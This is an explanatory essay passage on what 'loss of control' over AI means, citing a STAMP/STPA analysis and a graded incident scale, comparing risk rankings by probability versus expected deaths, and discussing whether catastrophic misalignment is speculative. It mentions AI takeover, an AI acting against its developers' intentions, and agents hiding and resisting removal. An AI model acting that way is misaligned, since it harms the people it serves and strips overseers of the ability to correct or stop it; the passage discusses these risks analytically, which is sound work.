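"Loss of control" can mean the moment when people can no longer stop an AI, or any failure of the arrangements meant to keep it within limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the second definition. It applies a safety engineering method that treats people, organisations and machines as one system of control, to find where that control can fail. By this definition, OpenAI lost control in July, although it could still switch its computers off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) uses a graded scale instead of a yes or no, and puts three incidents from that summer at Level 2.

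People also mean different things by "most serious". Suppose a hidden fault in water systems has a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people, while an AI takeover has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 8 billion. The water fault is 1,000 times more likely, but the takeover causes more deaths on average, 80,000 a year compared with 10. Two people who agreed on all these numbers would still rank the dangers differently if one went by likelihood and the other by average deaths.

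In practice they would not agree on the numbers, and the ranking by average toll depends almost entirely on a tiny probability that nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk because the true probability could be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more observations then settled the question. The nearest equivalent for AI would be experiments on whether agents can hide and resist removal, but each new model could change the answer.
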